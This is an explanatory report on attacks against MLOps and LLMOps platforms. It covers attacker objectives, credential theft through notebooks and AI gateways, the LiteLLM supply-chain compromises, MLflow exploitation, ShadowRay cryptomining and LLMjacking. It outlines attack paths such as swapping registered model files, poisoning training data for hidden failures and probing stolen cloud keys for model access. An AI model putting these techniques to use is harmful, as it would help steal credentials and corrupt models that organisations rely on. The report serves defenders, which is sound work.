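# Why attackers target MLOps and LLMOps platforms, from short-term evasion to long-term manipulation

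## What MLOps and LLMOps platforms are and what attackers want from them

An MLOps (machine learning operations) platform is a set of connected tools that an organisation uses to prepare data and to train, store, deploy and monitor machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from examples to classify or predict. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on these systems, dates the term to 2015. MLOps borrows heavily from DevOps, the software engineering practice of automating the steps between writing code and running it. Some organisations rent a complete platform, such as Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, while others assemble one from open-source parts such as MLflow and Kubeflow. An LLMOps platform is an MLOps platform for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots.

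Attackers want different things from MLOps and LLMOps platforms. One may want free computing power for a weekend, while another wants a model that will approve a certain kind of payment for months. The same platform can offer both, as the life cycle of a single model shows.

### The life of a model

A retail bank might use a model to score card payments for fraud. It trains the model on records of past payments, each labelled according to whether investigators found it fraudulent. Data engineers collect these records, remove errors and duplicates, and put them in a store that the training code can read. Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, call this the most critical phase because the quality of the model depends on the quality of the data. Both work for X-Force Red, the IBM team that tests companies' defences by attacking them.

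Data scientists then develop the model in notebooks, web documents in which they write a block of code, run it and see the result underneath. Large training runs need more processors than most banks own, so the platform sends the work to machines rented from a cloud provider. Each run produces a file, the trained model, which goes to the model registry. The registry stores approved model versions, and production systems fetch the models they run from it. *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), by the software security company JFrog, likens the registry to version control, which programmers use to track successive versions of their code.

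A new version must be approved before it reaches customers. In the process Patel and colleagues describe, approval combines automated performance tests with human review. Engineers then deploy the model by building it into an application or putting it on a server that answers requests from other programs. The bank runs its model on a server. Its payment system sends the server the details of each purchase and gets back a score. Monitoring tools record how fast the server answers and how much fraud the model misses.

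Criminals change their methods, so the bank retrains its model every week using a pipeline, an automated sequence of steps that turns data and code into a deployed model. The pipeline trains a new version, evaluates it and, if it passes, deploys it. JFrog points out that a machine-learning team can retrain its model every night if the data has changed, much as a software team might rebuild its program every night if the code has changed. An attacker who can alter the data therefore has a chance of changing the model the bank runs next week without touching any code. However, retraining can also undo an attacker's changes to the model file itself, because the next weekly run may replace that file.

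### What LLMOps adds

The bank also has a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Instead of training its own language model for the chatbot, the bank pays two outside providers to use theirs. Patel and colleagues treat LLMOps as a specialised subset of MLOps that keeps the pipeline's structure but replaces the model, data and evaluation stages with new versions. Several of the chatbot's parts have no real counterpart in the fraud system.

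The prompt store holds the standing instructions that the application sends to the language model with each customer's question. The bank's product terms and internal guides sit in a vector store, a database that finds passages by closeness of meaning. The application adds the best matches to the request to supply facts for the answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The request then goes through an AI gateway, a service that forwards an organisation's requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. A key works like a password, and the provider bills the bank for any use of it, no matter who uses it.

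The chatbot's behavior can therefore change faster than the fraud model's. Changing how the fraud model behaves requires changing the training data or the model file, whereas the chatbot's answers can change as soon as somebody edits a prompt or a document. That edit needs no training run, and no approval step unless the bank has set one up.

### Four things an attacker can be after

Patel and colleagues name four properties of these systems that attackers try to affect: integrity, availability, confidentiality and operating cost. The bank can serve as an example for all four.

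An attacker with an integrity objective wants a model or pipeline to behave wrongly. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) specifies that the wrong predictions are ones that suit the attacker. A gang with stolen card numbers, for example, needs the fraud model to score the gang's purchases as safe, and random errors do little to help.

An attacker with an availability objective wants to make the system unusable, and might flood the scoring server with requests until it can't answer while a customer waits at the till. An attacker with a confidentiality objective wants to steal secrets, which at the bank include customers' payment histories and the fraud model itself.

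Attackers with the cost objective want to use what the victim pays for or to increase the victim's spending. If an outsider copies a key from the bank's gateway and uses it to run a private chatbot business, the bank gets the bill. This is LLMjacking, the use of another party's paid or self-hosted language models without permission.

NIST recognises only three kinds of violation for predictive models. It counts attacks that waste a model's energy and time as availability violations, and it uses "privacy" where most security specialists would say "confidentiality". There is a good case for counting cost separately when the target is a whole platform. In the LLMjacking example, the only harm is a larger bill, since the chatbot still answers correctly, the service stays up and no customer record leaves the bank.

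### From immediate aims to long-term manipulation

The four objectives describe what an attacker damages or takes. In the January 2026 version of their survey, Patel and colleagues organise motives by how long the attacker needs the gain to last. These motives range from immediate and tactical ones, such as slipping past a detector or making a system less reliable, to strategic ones, which involve persistent access and long-term manipulation.

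In this report, a tactical objective is a one-time gain the attacker wants soon, such as getting one input past a detector. A strategic objective is a gain that depends on access or influence lasting for weeks or longer. For example, a thief who needs one large purchase to go through tonight has a tactical objective, while a gang that wants the bank's model to ignore a particular type of merchant all year has a strategic one, though both are attacking integrity.

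Patel and colleagues place economic motives between short-term evasion and long-term manipulation. Attackers may drive up a victim's cloud bill, or steal models and datasets to speed up their own development. Others try to extract personal information that a model has memorised from its training data. Attackers seeking long-term manipulation can poison training data or corrupt a model, leaving hidden failures that outlast the original break-in.

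Their account also includes damage to trust, which doesn't fit neatly under any of the four objectives. One of their examples is chaff, junk data sent to a machine-learning system to degrade it. Suppose someone swamps the bank's fraud team with false alarms. The attack may stop after a day, but its effect can outlast that tactical effort, because by then the investigators may have stopped believing the scores and gone back to checking payments by hand.

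Patel and colleagues mention persistent access and long-term manipulation together, but the two are different. Persistent access is an intruder's ability to return to a system after restarts, updates or password changes. Long-term manipulation is a change to data, models or pipelines that keeps working even after the intruder has lost access. An intruder can keep a working login to the bank's platform for a year without changing anything. Another who alters some training records and is caught and removed the same day can still influence the model for as long as those records stay in the data.

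Hawkins and Thompson's list is shorter and closer to ordinary crime, with four entries. The first is cost reduction for the attacker, since stealing a trained model or its data is cheaper than building one. This is a confidentiality objective in the fourfold scheme above. The second is sensitive data, such as health records in a training set or the documents that a chatbot retrieves. The third is extortion, where the attacker threatens to publish stolen data or models unless the owner pays. The last is denial of service, which includes poisoning a model or giving it hidden behaviour to make it unreliable.

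The two accounts agree on theft and disruption but differ on some other motives. Hawkins and Thompson add extortion, which explains how a thief with no use for the bank's data can still make money from it. They don't list running up the victim's bill or quietly steering a model over a long period. Where they mention poisoning as a motive, the purpose is to break the model, while Patel and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants the model to keep working apart from the hidden failure.

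Both lists are best read as informed accounts of what an attacker could gain, not as counts of what intruders have done. Patel and colleagues draw on real incidents and on red-team exercises, in which hired or in-house specialists play the attacker. Hawkins and Thompson write that attackers are "likely motivated" to exploit weak controls on these platforms, and they published this assessment with a tool for simulating such attacks. They also note that the first known real-world attack on an AI framework came to light only in 2024.

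### The model, the platform and what lies beyond it

People use "attacking AI" for at least three activities that have little in common in practice.

An attacker can target a model through its ordinary inputs. Most evasion works this way, with the attacker crafting an input that the unchanged model misjudges. Hawkins and Thompson give the example of a spammer who words an email to get past a filter. At the bank, a criminal with stolen cards might keep each purchase small and unremarkable. Neither needs an account on an MLOps platform.

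An attack on the platform that produces the model starts like most other break-ins. In one scenario that Hawkins and Thompson describe, the attacker tricks a data scientist into authorising a login to Azure Machine Learning, then uses that access to download the organisation's models. In another, the attacker finds a key to the BigML platform in public source code and copies private datasets. With enough permissions, the same kind of access would let an intruder change training data or replace a model in the registry, neither of which an attacker can do directly by making card purchases.

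The third activity is using the platform to reach other systems. The bank's training jobs need to read customer records, so the platform connects to the database that holds them. An intruder may want that database and have no interest in machine learning. MLOps platforms suit this purpose because they routinely run code that users submit and tend to hold credentials for many other systems.

NIST separates the first activity from the other two. Its taxonomy covers attacks on machine learning itself and leaves attacks on the platforms where AI systems run to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is reasonable for a standards agency, but an attacker can combine both kinds of attack. Somebody who wants to evade the bank's fraud model can do it from outside by trial and error, or can break in first, study the model and then evade it with far fewer failures. If evasion from outside works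 well enough, breaking in adds needless effort and risk. Claims that attackers target MLOps platforms in order to evade detectors therefore need care, because some attackers may do this, but evasion alone often doesn't require it.

### How much the attacker knows

A break-in helps with evasion mainly by giving the attacker knowledge of the system. NIST defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send it inputs and look at the outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data, the model's architecture and the settings used in training. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

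NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind and calls the assumptions behind white-box attacks very strong. Researchers study white-box attacks mostly to find out how a system would hold up in the worst case. That seems right for a model that attackers can see only from outside. On an MLOps platform, though, the same login may give access to the model file, the training data and the training code, so white-box knowledge can be the ordinary result of one successful phishing email. Patel and colleagues describe attackers who start with public information, gain partial inside knowledge from leaked documents or stolen credentials, and reach white-box knowledge through an insider's role or an administrator's account.

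NIST notes that access to a model's parameters, data or code can be crucial to a stronger attack even when the attacker can't modify them. At the bank, an intruder with read-only access to the registry could copy the fraud model and test thousands of made-up payments against the copy. The bank's monitoring tools wouldn't record those tests because they would never reach the bank.

### MITRE ATLAS

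Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of attacks kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. According to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*, it began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and took its present name a year later. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics, such as gaining initial access, and lists the techniques that serve each one. A "tactic" in ATLAS is a step or purpose within an attack, so the term doesn't indicate whether the attacker's objective is tactical or strategic.

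The catalogue grows quickly. *MITRE ATLAS*, an outside capture of the May 2026 edition, lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques. The September 2025 edition had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), though the two counts may treat sub-techniques differently. The data file in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has the version number 2026.07. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so more editions have likely followed. Several large banks, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds, contributed to the recent additions. Part of the growth covers AI agents, which act with little human oversight. NIST (2026) also addresses agents in a draft taxonomy that it released for comment on 9 November.

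Since September 2025 MITRE has also graded the evidence behind each technique. The grade "feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. An entry in ATLAS therefore does not prove that a criminal has ever used the technique. The same caution applies to surveys organised around ATLAS, such as the one by Patel and colleagues.

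## Why one break-in reaches so much

An MLOps platform saves work by connecting its parts, so users don't have to log in again at each stage of a model's life. An attacker who gets into one part can often use the same connections to reach the others, so a stolen login may be more useful to them than one for a system that does only one job.

### Keys, connections and permissions

Much of what an intruder finds on these platforms is access to other systems, and AI gateways are the clearest case. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from the cloud security company Wiz, calls the problem "credential concentration" and gives the example of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. Besides the provider keys, a LiteLLM server may have permissions in the organisation's cloud account and connections to the internal tools that AI agents use. Anyone who breaks into the bank's gateway gets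 both providers' keys and perhaps a route to the customer database.

Credentials accumulate in training systems less deliberately. Data scientists need passwords to read a database or save a result, and those passwords end up wherever the code runs. In *Becoming the trainer*, an account of X-Force Red's attacks on training systems, Hawkins points to notebooks and environment variables (settings that a program reads from the machine it runs on). On rented training machines, these variables often include logins for other parts of the platform or for the organisation's main data store.

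The parts also rely on each other in ways that bypass their separate access controls. Amazon's SageMaker platform has a model registry, but the model files sit in S3, Amazon's general storage service. Hawkins shows that an attacker who can write to S3 needs only read access to SageMaker to replace a registered model's file, so securing the registry alone doesn't protect the model. Whoever deploys that model next runs the attacker's file. Hawkins calls this model poisoning, though the training data doesn't change. Some model formats can also contain code that runs when the file is loaded, so the replacement can give the attacker control of the server that runs the model.

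Automation can then carry a change to systems the intruder can't log in to. Training environments commonly fetch updated code from a shared repository and run it. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker finds a token for the company's code repository on a shared drive. The token is a string that works like a password for programs, and the attacker uses it to edit a project file. The training environment later fetches the file and runs it on a SageMaker machine, which opens a connection back to the attacker, who never needed a SageMaker login.

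How far an intruder gets depends on permissions, and data scientists tend to have many. Hawkins recommends protecting data scientists' accounts as carefully as those of database administrators. Read-only access to SageMaker and S3 is enough to copy the registered models. Planting a script that runs when a notebook server starts requires administrative access to SageMaker, but the script then has full control of the machine. Programs also have accounts, called service accounts, and one with needlessly wide permissions is as useful to an intruder as an employee's login.

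Ollama, Langflow, ChromaDB and several other tools ship with no authentication, according to Wiz, so anyone who can reach the server over the network can use them. This is convenient for trying out a tool on a laptop but becomes dangerous when someone moves the same setup to a public server. Default settings also made a flaw in MLflow easier to exploit. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4035*, versions before 3.11.0 could send secrets from the server's environment variables to an address of the attacker's choosing. The attacker needed an account only if the operator had turned on password protection, which was off by default.

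### From a data scientist's login to the tracking server

One path that Hawkins describes combines several of these weaknesses, and X-Force Red has carried out attacks of this kind on its clients.

The attack starts with phishing, which gives the attacker a foothold on the company's internal network but no access to its machine learning systems. The attacker then gains higher privileges in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts across a company network. With these privileges, the attacker can access other employees' computers, including a data scientist's workstation that holds their credentials for Azure Machine Learning.

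With those credentials, the attacker can log in to the platform as the data scientist and open that person's notebooks. One notebook sends the results of training runs to an MLflow tracking server, a separate system that records each run and the model it produced. In that notebook, the attacker can find the server's address, along with its username and password in plain text.

That password gives the attacker access to MLflow, which the Azure login didn't cover. The attacker then lists the models in MLflow's registry, picks one and downloads it with all its files. MLflow's normal API allows this for any user with the right password, so the last stage doesn't depend on a software flaw.

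Hawkins advises companies to keep such passwords in a secrets manager, a service that encrypts them and provides them on request. This would keep the passwords from an intruder who can only read the notebook, but one who can also run it may be able to fetch them the way the notebook does. The fix therefore helps most when the company also limits what each account can request.

X-Force Red's tests show that this attack works against real companies, but not how often criminals use it. The attacker in this scenario already had high privileges on the company network before reaching the platform, and could probably have done serious damage without the platform. The platform gave the attacker access to the models and a second system to search.

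### The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

An attacker can also reach many organisations at once by tampering with software they all install. TeamPCP, a criminal group that emerged in late 2025, tampered with LiteLLM in March 2026 after getting in through a security tool.

Aqua Security's Trivy scans software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua disclosed a break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Aqua as saying that the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones. On 19 March TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy.

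LiteLLM's build pipeline, which tests and packages each release, automatically installed the Trivy scanner. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malicious scanner could read the build environment. TeamPCP took LiteLLM's publishing tokens for PyPI, the public index programmers install Python software from, out of that environment. On 24 March the group used them to publish two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The project's public source code did not contain the malicious code, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that the attackers uploaded both versions straight to PyPI.

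The malicious versions searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. The second, more aggressive version ran whenever any Python program started, even one unrelated to LiteLLM, according to Endor Labs researchers cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. The malware also tried to spread to neighbouring machines and to install a service that would let the attackers return. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware seriously disrupted McMahon's own computer.

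Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. Wiz, in *Three's a Crowd* (2026), puts publication at about 8:30 and removal at 11:25, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. LiteLLM and Wiz roughly agree on when the availability ended, so they differ mostly on when it began.

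PyPI's download figures fit the longer period better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and it puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 1,700 installs a minute. At that rate, all versions together would have only 68,000 installs in 40 minutes. They would have about 260,000 in two and a half hours, and the malicious downloads would be a little under half of those.

That share matches PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs don't "pin" a version, so they fetch the newest release instead of a fixed one. Organisations that did pin were safe unless they upgraded that day. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs to run, were also safe because LiteLLM had pinned the components inside it.

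The theft was still very large. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen files and traced 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. CloudSEK, another security firm, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations in a separate dataset. It stressed that exposure doesn't mean anyone had used the stolen credentials to break into them. The true number of exposed organisations could be higher, since many of the files contain nothing that identifies an owner.

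### A second compromise in October

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM (2026) confirms that this time the project's own release pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0.

After March, LiteLLM stopped relying on long-lived publishing tokens and let PyPI issue short-lived ones to an approved pipeline. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project also signed its container images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, to publish releases. These measures closed the route that TeamPCP had used, but the October attacker took over the pipeline itself.

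Early reports, including Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), repeated LiteLLM's initial belief that the attacker had found its engineers' tokens in the logs of an exposed internal gateway. LiteLLM later said that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete, and published a full analysis on 23 October. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises that analysis, which gives a more mundane explanation.

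On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to one of the company's experimental platforms for AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a token for GitHub, the service that hosts LiteLLM's code. The platform needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one belonged to the organisation's owner and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker control of every LiteLLM repository. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed a rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker used one stolen token to start a malicious release and the other to approve it.

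The package was on PyPI for less than two hours and drew about 49,000 downloads, by Wiz's count. Help Net Security cites 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week. At that rate, downloads of the malicious release would equal about a fifth of normal traffic for that period, compared with nearly half in March. More users may have been pinning versions by then, but the two download counts come from different sources. Container images offered less protection than in March because several public ones contained the malware for about two and a half hours. Customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise images were unaffected.

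The October malware also targeted AI more heavily. Besides the usual cloud and developer credentials, it looked for login files belonging to AI coding tools and queried the gateway's database for the provider keys stored there. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could access. These actions suggest that the attacker wanted access to AI models, but they don't show how many keys the malware obtained.

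### The August 2026 attacks on MLflow

Attackers who exploited MLflow in August 2026 needed no stolen credential to start. MLflow can notify other systems of changes, such as a new model version, by sending a message to a web address, and it has a function for testing that address. Before version 3.15.0, anyone who could reach the server could use this function without logging in, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-64849 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities.

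MLflow checked the address it was given, but if that address redirected to a second one, MLflow followed the redirect without the same check. An attacker could therefore make the server send a request to a place that outsiders can't reach, and then read the reply.

The most useful such place is the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine can look up information about itself, often including temporary credentials for its cloud account. The service is protected largely by accepting requests only from the machine itself. An outsider who sends the request through MLflow can get the credentials of the server's service account and do whatever that account is allowed to do. For a tracking server, that may well include reading or replacing stored models. These credentials usually expire within hours, but the attacker can get new ones until somebody updates MLflow.

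Cyber Daily reports that the flaw became public on 2 August and received its official number on 17 August, and that attackers were targeting it within hours. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* confirms that they used it to steal credentials and other secrets. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), links to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. There is little doubt that the attacks happened, but MLflow's popularity doesn't show how many servers lost credentials.

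### How common the software is

Wiz found self-hosted AI software in 90% of cloud environments. It found managed AI services, which a cloud provider runs for the customer, in 81%, and self-hosted models in 63%. In a separate count, LiteLLM alone was present in 36%.

Wiz attributes the first three figures to its *State of AI in the Cloud* report and the LiteLLM figure to its own data, but doesn't explain in its articles on the attacks how it counted. Wiz sells cloud security tools, and if it counted its customers' environments, as seems likely, the figures describe organisations that use the cloud heavily and pay to protect it. "AI software" is also a broad category, so the 90% could include both an environment with one forgotten test installation and a bank that runs every customer enquiry through a gateway.

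Download counts are even harder to interpret. SecurityWeek reports more than 60 million downloads a month for MLflow, and ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million for LiteLLM. An automated pipeline may download the same package every time it runs, so one company can account for thousands of downloads a month. The counts are a better guide to how quickly a malicious release could spread than to how many organisations use the software.

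None of these figures measures exposure. A gateway on the bank's internal network counts as installed, but an outsider can't connect to it. If the bank puts it on the public internet, it is exposed, though it may still have a strong password and hold nothing of value. It is compromised only once somebody has broken in. Wiz advises companies to treat any AI server on the internet without authentication as already compromised. That rule is sensible for a security team deciding what to fix first, but using it to estimate the number of victims would probably give too high a count.

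### How different these platforms are from software-build systems

Most of what made these attacks effective is also true of ordinary software-build systems, which hold many passwords, run code automatically and have permission to put things into production. Trivy has no special connection to AI, and TeamPCP used the same stolen-token method against telnyx, a Python package for a communications service. The archive that Hudson Rock examined came largely from build machines and held Salesforce and Slack secrets as well as keys for AI providers. Investigators cited by Infosecurity Magazine think TeamPCP chose developer and security tools because they often run with high privileges and can reach sensitive credentials.

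In October the security company Check Point described two flaws in LiteLLM, an AI gateway, both since fixed. One let a user with read-only access take over the gateway, and the other let any user divert the gateway's requests to an outside server and capture the provider keys. According to ITPro, Check Point placed both in "well understood classes of security error". An AI gateway is much like a password store with a billing account attached, and companies have known for years that password stores need strong protection.

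One difference, though, is the cost of the hardware. A build server can do most of its work on cheap processors, but training a large model takes expensive ones. An attacker with an account that can start training jobs can usually rent them at the victim's expense. Hawkins lists free computing among an attacker's gains from a hijacked model server. This makes a break-in profitable even for someone who finds no interesting data or has no buyer for it. A gateway offers something similar without processors of its own, because its keys give access to computing at the model providers, billed to the victim.

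Model files are another difference, though more one of degree, since thieves have always wanted source code too. But a trained model is a finished product that may have cost a great deal to make, and a thief can use it as soon as it is copied. Hawkins notes that, besides helping with evasion, a stolen model may contain embedded passwords. Model theft matters most for organisations that train their own models. The bank's chatbot runs on models that belong to its providers, so an intruder in the bank's gateway can use those models but can't copy their files.

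For long-term manipulation, the most important difference is that models are harder to inspect than software packages. After the March attack, LiteLLM checked its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 by comparing each package with the source code it was supposed to come from. The same comparison would have exposed the extra files in October's malicious release, which carried a valid signature, because the public source code for version 1.107.0 was clean.

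Nobody can check the bank's fraud model this way, because the file is mostly numbers and no reviewer can tell from reading them that the model will approve a criminal's payments. The bank can record a digital fingerprint of each file when training finishes and compare it before deployment, which would catch the file swap that Hawkins carried out on SageMaker. It wouldn't catch a model that the bank had trained on altered records, because the fingerprint would still match. To catch that, the bank would have to test how the model behaves, and it can only test the kinds of payment it thinks to try.

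In the LiteLLM and MLflow attacks, though, the reported thefts were of credentials, which an attacker can steal without understanding the model.

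## Using the victim's computing and model access for profit

An intruder who finds no secrets to sell can still profit from a stolen credential by using services the victim pays for. At the bank, the intruder could use the rented processors or the language models behind the gateway.

### Three attacks on cost

Some digital currencies give new coins to people whose computers do a certain kind of calculation, known as mining. More processing power earns more coins. In cryptojacking, an attacker mines on someone else's machines and keeps the coins.

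LLMjacking gives attackers a model's answers rather than cryptocurrency. They can use the answers or sell the access to others. Providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. These tokens are unrelated to the access tokens that attackers stole from LiteLLM.

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker runs up the bill only to hurt the victim and has no use for the computing itself.

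| Attack | Who pays | Who gains | How soon the victim is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | The owner of the machines, in lost capacity and sometimes a larger bill | The attacker, in coins | Within minutes if someone watches network traffic, but possibly after months if the miner holds back |
| LLMjacking | The account holder, for every token, or the owner of a self-hosted model | The attacker, or a reseller and its customers | Within hours if spending alerts are on, otherwise when the bill comes |
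| Denial of wallet | The account holder | Nobody directly, though perhaps a rival or an extortionist | Usually within hours, because the attacker wants high spending |

Mining may not increase the bank's bill. If the bank has already rented a group of machines for the month, a miner on the idle processors adds nothing to the rent but slows training runs. The bill does grow if the platform rents extra machines whenever the existing ones are busy. LLMjacking usually costs the victim money directly because the provider charges for every request. A self-hosted model has no such charge, so the owner may notice only that the machine is busy.

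### Mining on Ray clusters

The largest mining campaigns described here targeted Ray, an open-source framework that splits a computing job among a group of machines, called a cluster. Companies use Ray clusters to train and run models. Anyone who can connect to a cluster's control page can submit any program as a job, and Ray doesn't check who they are. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, considers this part of the design because it expects people to run Ray only on a closed network.

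Oligo Security, which named the flaw ShadowRay, found that common setup files could leave the control page open to the internet. Because Anyscale disputed that this was a flaw, many scanning tools ignored it, so a security team could get a clean report on an exposed cluster.

*ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of cyberattacks, dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of which were already running cryptocurrency miners or giving an attacker remote control. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in a mining pool, whose members combine their computing power and share the rewards.

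The attackers also copied scrambled passwords from some machines. They could have accessed database passwords, keys to OpenAI accounts and the models themselves, but Oligo mostly describes what an attacker could have done with this access.

Oligo estimated that the computing hardware attackers may have controlled through ShadowRay was worth "almost a billion USD". Patel and colleagues give $1 billion as the value of the stolen data, but Oligo's original figure is for hardware. Oligo also notes that the most expensive machines on Amazon's cloud rented for up to $858,480 a year. A billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of them for a year, so hundreds of clusters could plausibly add up to that much. The estimate doesn't measure what the victims lost or what the miners earned.

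Anyscale had still not changed the design when a group calling itself IronErn440 began a larger campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) investigated it for Oligo in November 2025 and write in *ShadowRay 2.0* that it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers submitted a job to an exposed cluster, counted its processors, and then used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every machine.

The program was designed to use about 60% of a cluster's processors, which left enough for the owner's work to continue. It disguised its processes as ordinary system services and hid its use of graphics processors, the expensive chips that do most AI training, from Ray's monitoring. In one case, Ray's dashboard showed 0% use while the miner occupied nearly 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Several clusters ran at 99% of processor capacity, however, so the attackers weren't equally careful everywhere.

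Other criminals wanted the same clusters, so IronErn440's scripts shut down rival miners and blocked connections to rival pools. Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes, and compromised clusters searched the internet for other exposed clusters to infect. The attackers distributed their programs through GitLab, a code-hosting service, until it removed their account on 5 November. Within days they had moved to GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account in under two hours.

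The attackers also stole database credentials and used some clusters to attack other websites. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz warn that attackers could have stolen custom models from the machines, but don't document any such theft.

They also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The total includes decoys (honeypots) that researchers set up to record attacks, and Oligo had confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

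### A miner on an AI gateway

In June 2026 the security company Darktrace detected a miner on a machine named LiteLLM-Proxy. The machine ran the LiteLLM gateway and had permission to use the language models that Amazon rents out through its Bedrock service. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reproduces Darktrace's account.

The machine accepted remote login attempts from anywhere on the internet. Darktrace recorded many short connections that looked like password guessing, but couldn't confirm that any succeeded. The machine then downloaded a 3.42-megabyte file from an address that appeared to host mining software, and a few minutes later it began contacting a mining pool. Darktrace's analysts alerted the customer, and the machine was then shut down.

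As far as Darktrace could tell, the attacker used the gateway only for its computing power, even though its access to Bedrock was probably worth much more. The next day, someone using another account's long-term key tried and failed to list and call models on Bedrock. Darktrace found too little evidence to connect the two events.

In SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026), Sean Malone, the chief information security officer of BeyondTrust, calls the hijacking a cloud intrusion pattern that dates back to at least 2018. He argues that the gateway matters only because of how much else an intruder can reach from it. That seems right, because mining software runs on almost any rented machine, and an automated attack could have found this one without anybody knowing it was a gateway. The decoys in Wiz's 90-day study also attracted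 miners, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

### How LLMjacking works

Brucato (2024) named the practice in *LLMjacking*, written for the cloud security company Sysdig, and described an early case. The attackers stole cloud credentials from a web server with a known vulnerability, then ran a script to check which of ten AI services the credentials gave access to.

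On Bedrock, the attackers tested whether an account had access to a model without running a real query, by sending a request with a deliberate mistake in it. An account without access would get a refusal, while an account with access would get an error message about the mistake. The attackers also checked whether the victim recorded the text of requests, since a victim who did could later read everything they had asked.

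Brucato found signs that the attackers were using a reverse proxy, a server that accepts requests from many users and forwards them through a pool of accounts. A reseller can use one to sell access without showing customers the stolen keys. If one key stops working, the proxy can switch to another.

Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that some attackers had begun turning on models that the victim had never enabled, and some had begun disabling request logging instead of avoiding accounts that used it. Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024.

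Not every attacker checked whether prompts were being recorded, so Sysdig could read many of them. About 95% were role-play. One user, apparently a student at a Russian university, wanted help with a project about chatbots. Amazon and other companies had restricted their services in Russia, so stolen access was valuable there even to people who could afford a subscription. Sysdig found that motives ranged from free personal use to selling access to people banned by providers or living in sanctioned countries.

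### What a stolen key can cost

The victim's daily loss is easy to calculate if the attacker uses the account at a steady rate:

loss per day = tokens per minute × price per token × 1,440

The last number is the minutes in a day. Brucato applied this calculation to Anthropic's Claude 2, which Amazon offered on Bedrock with an initial limit of 500,000 tokens a minute. A thousand tokens cost $0.008 as input and $0.024 as output, so Brucato used the average of $0.016, which gives $8 a minute. Because the limit applied separately in each of Amazon's regions, an attacker could reach it in four regions at once, for $32 a minute or $46,080 a day.

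*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) confirms that this was a modelled worst case. It assumes that the attacker hits the limit in all four regions all day and that half the tokens are output. Chat applications usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, so input tends to make up more than half. If input made up three-quarters, the average price would fall to $0.012 per thousand tokens and the daily loss to $34,560.

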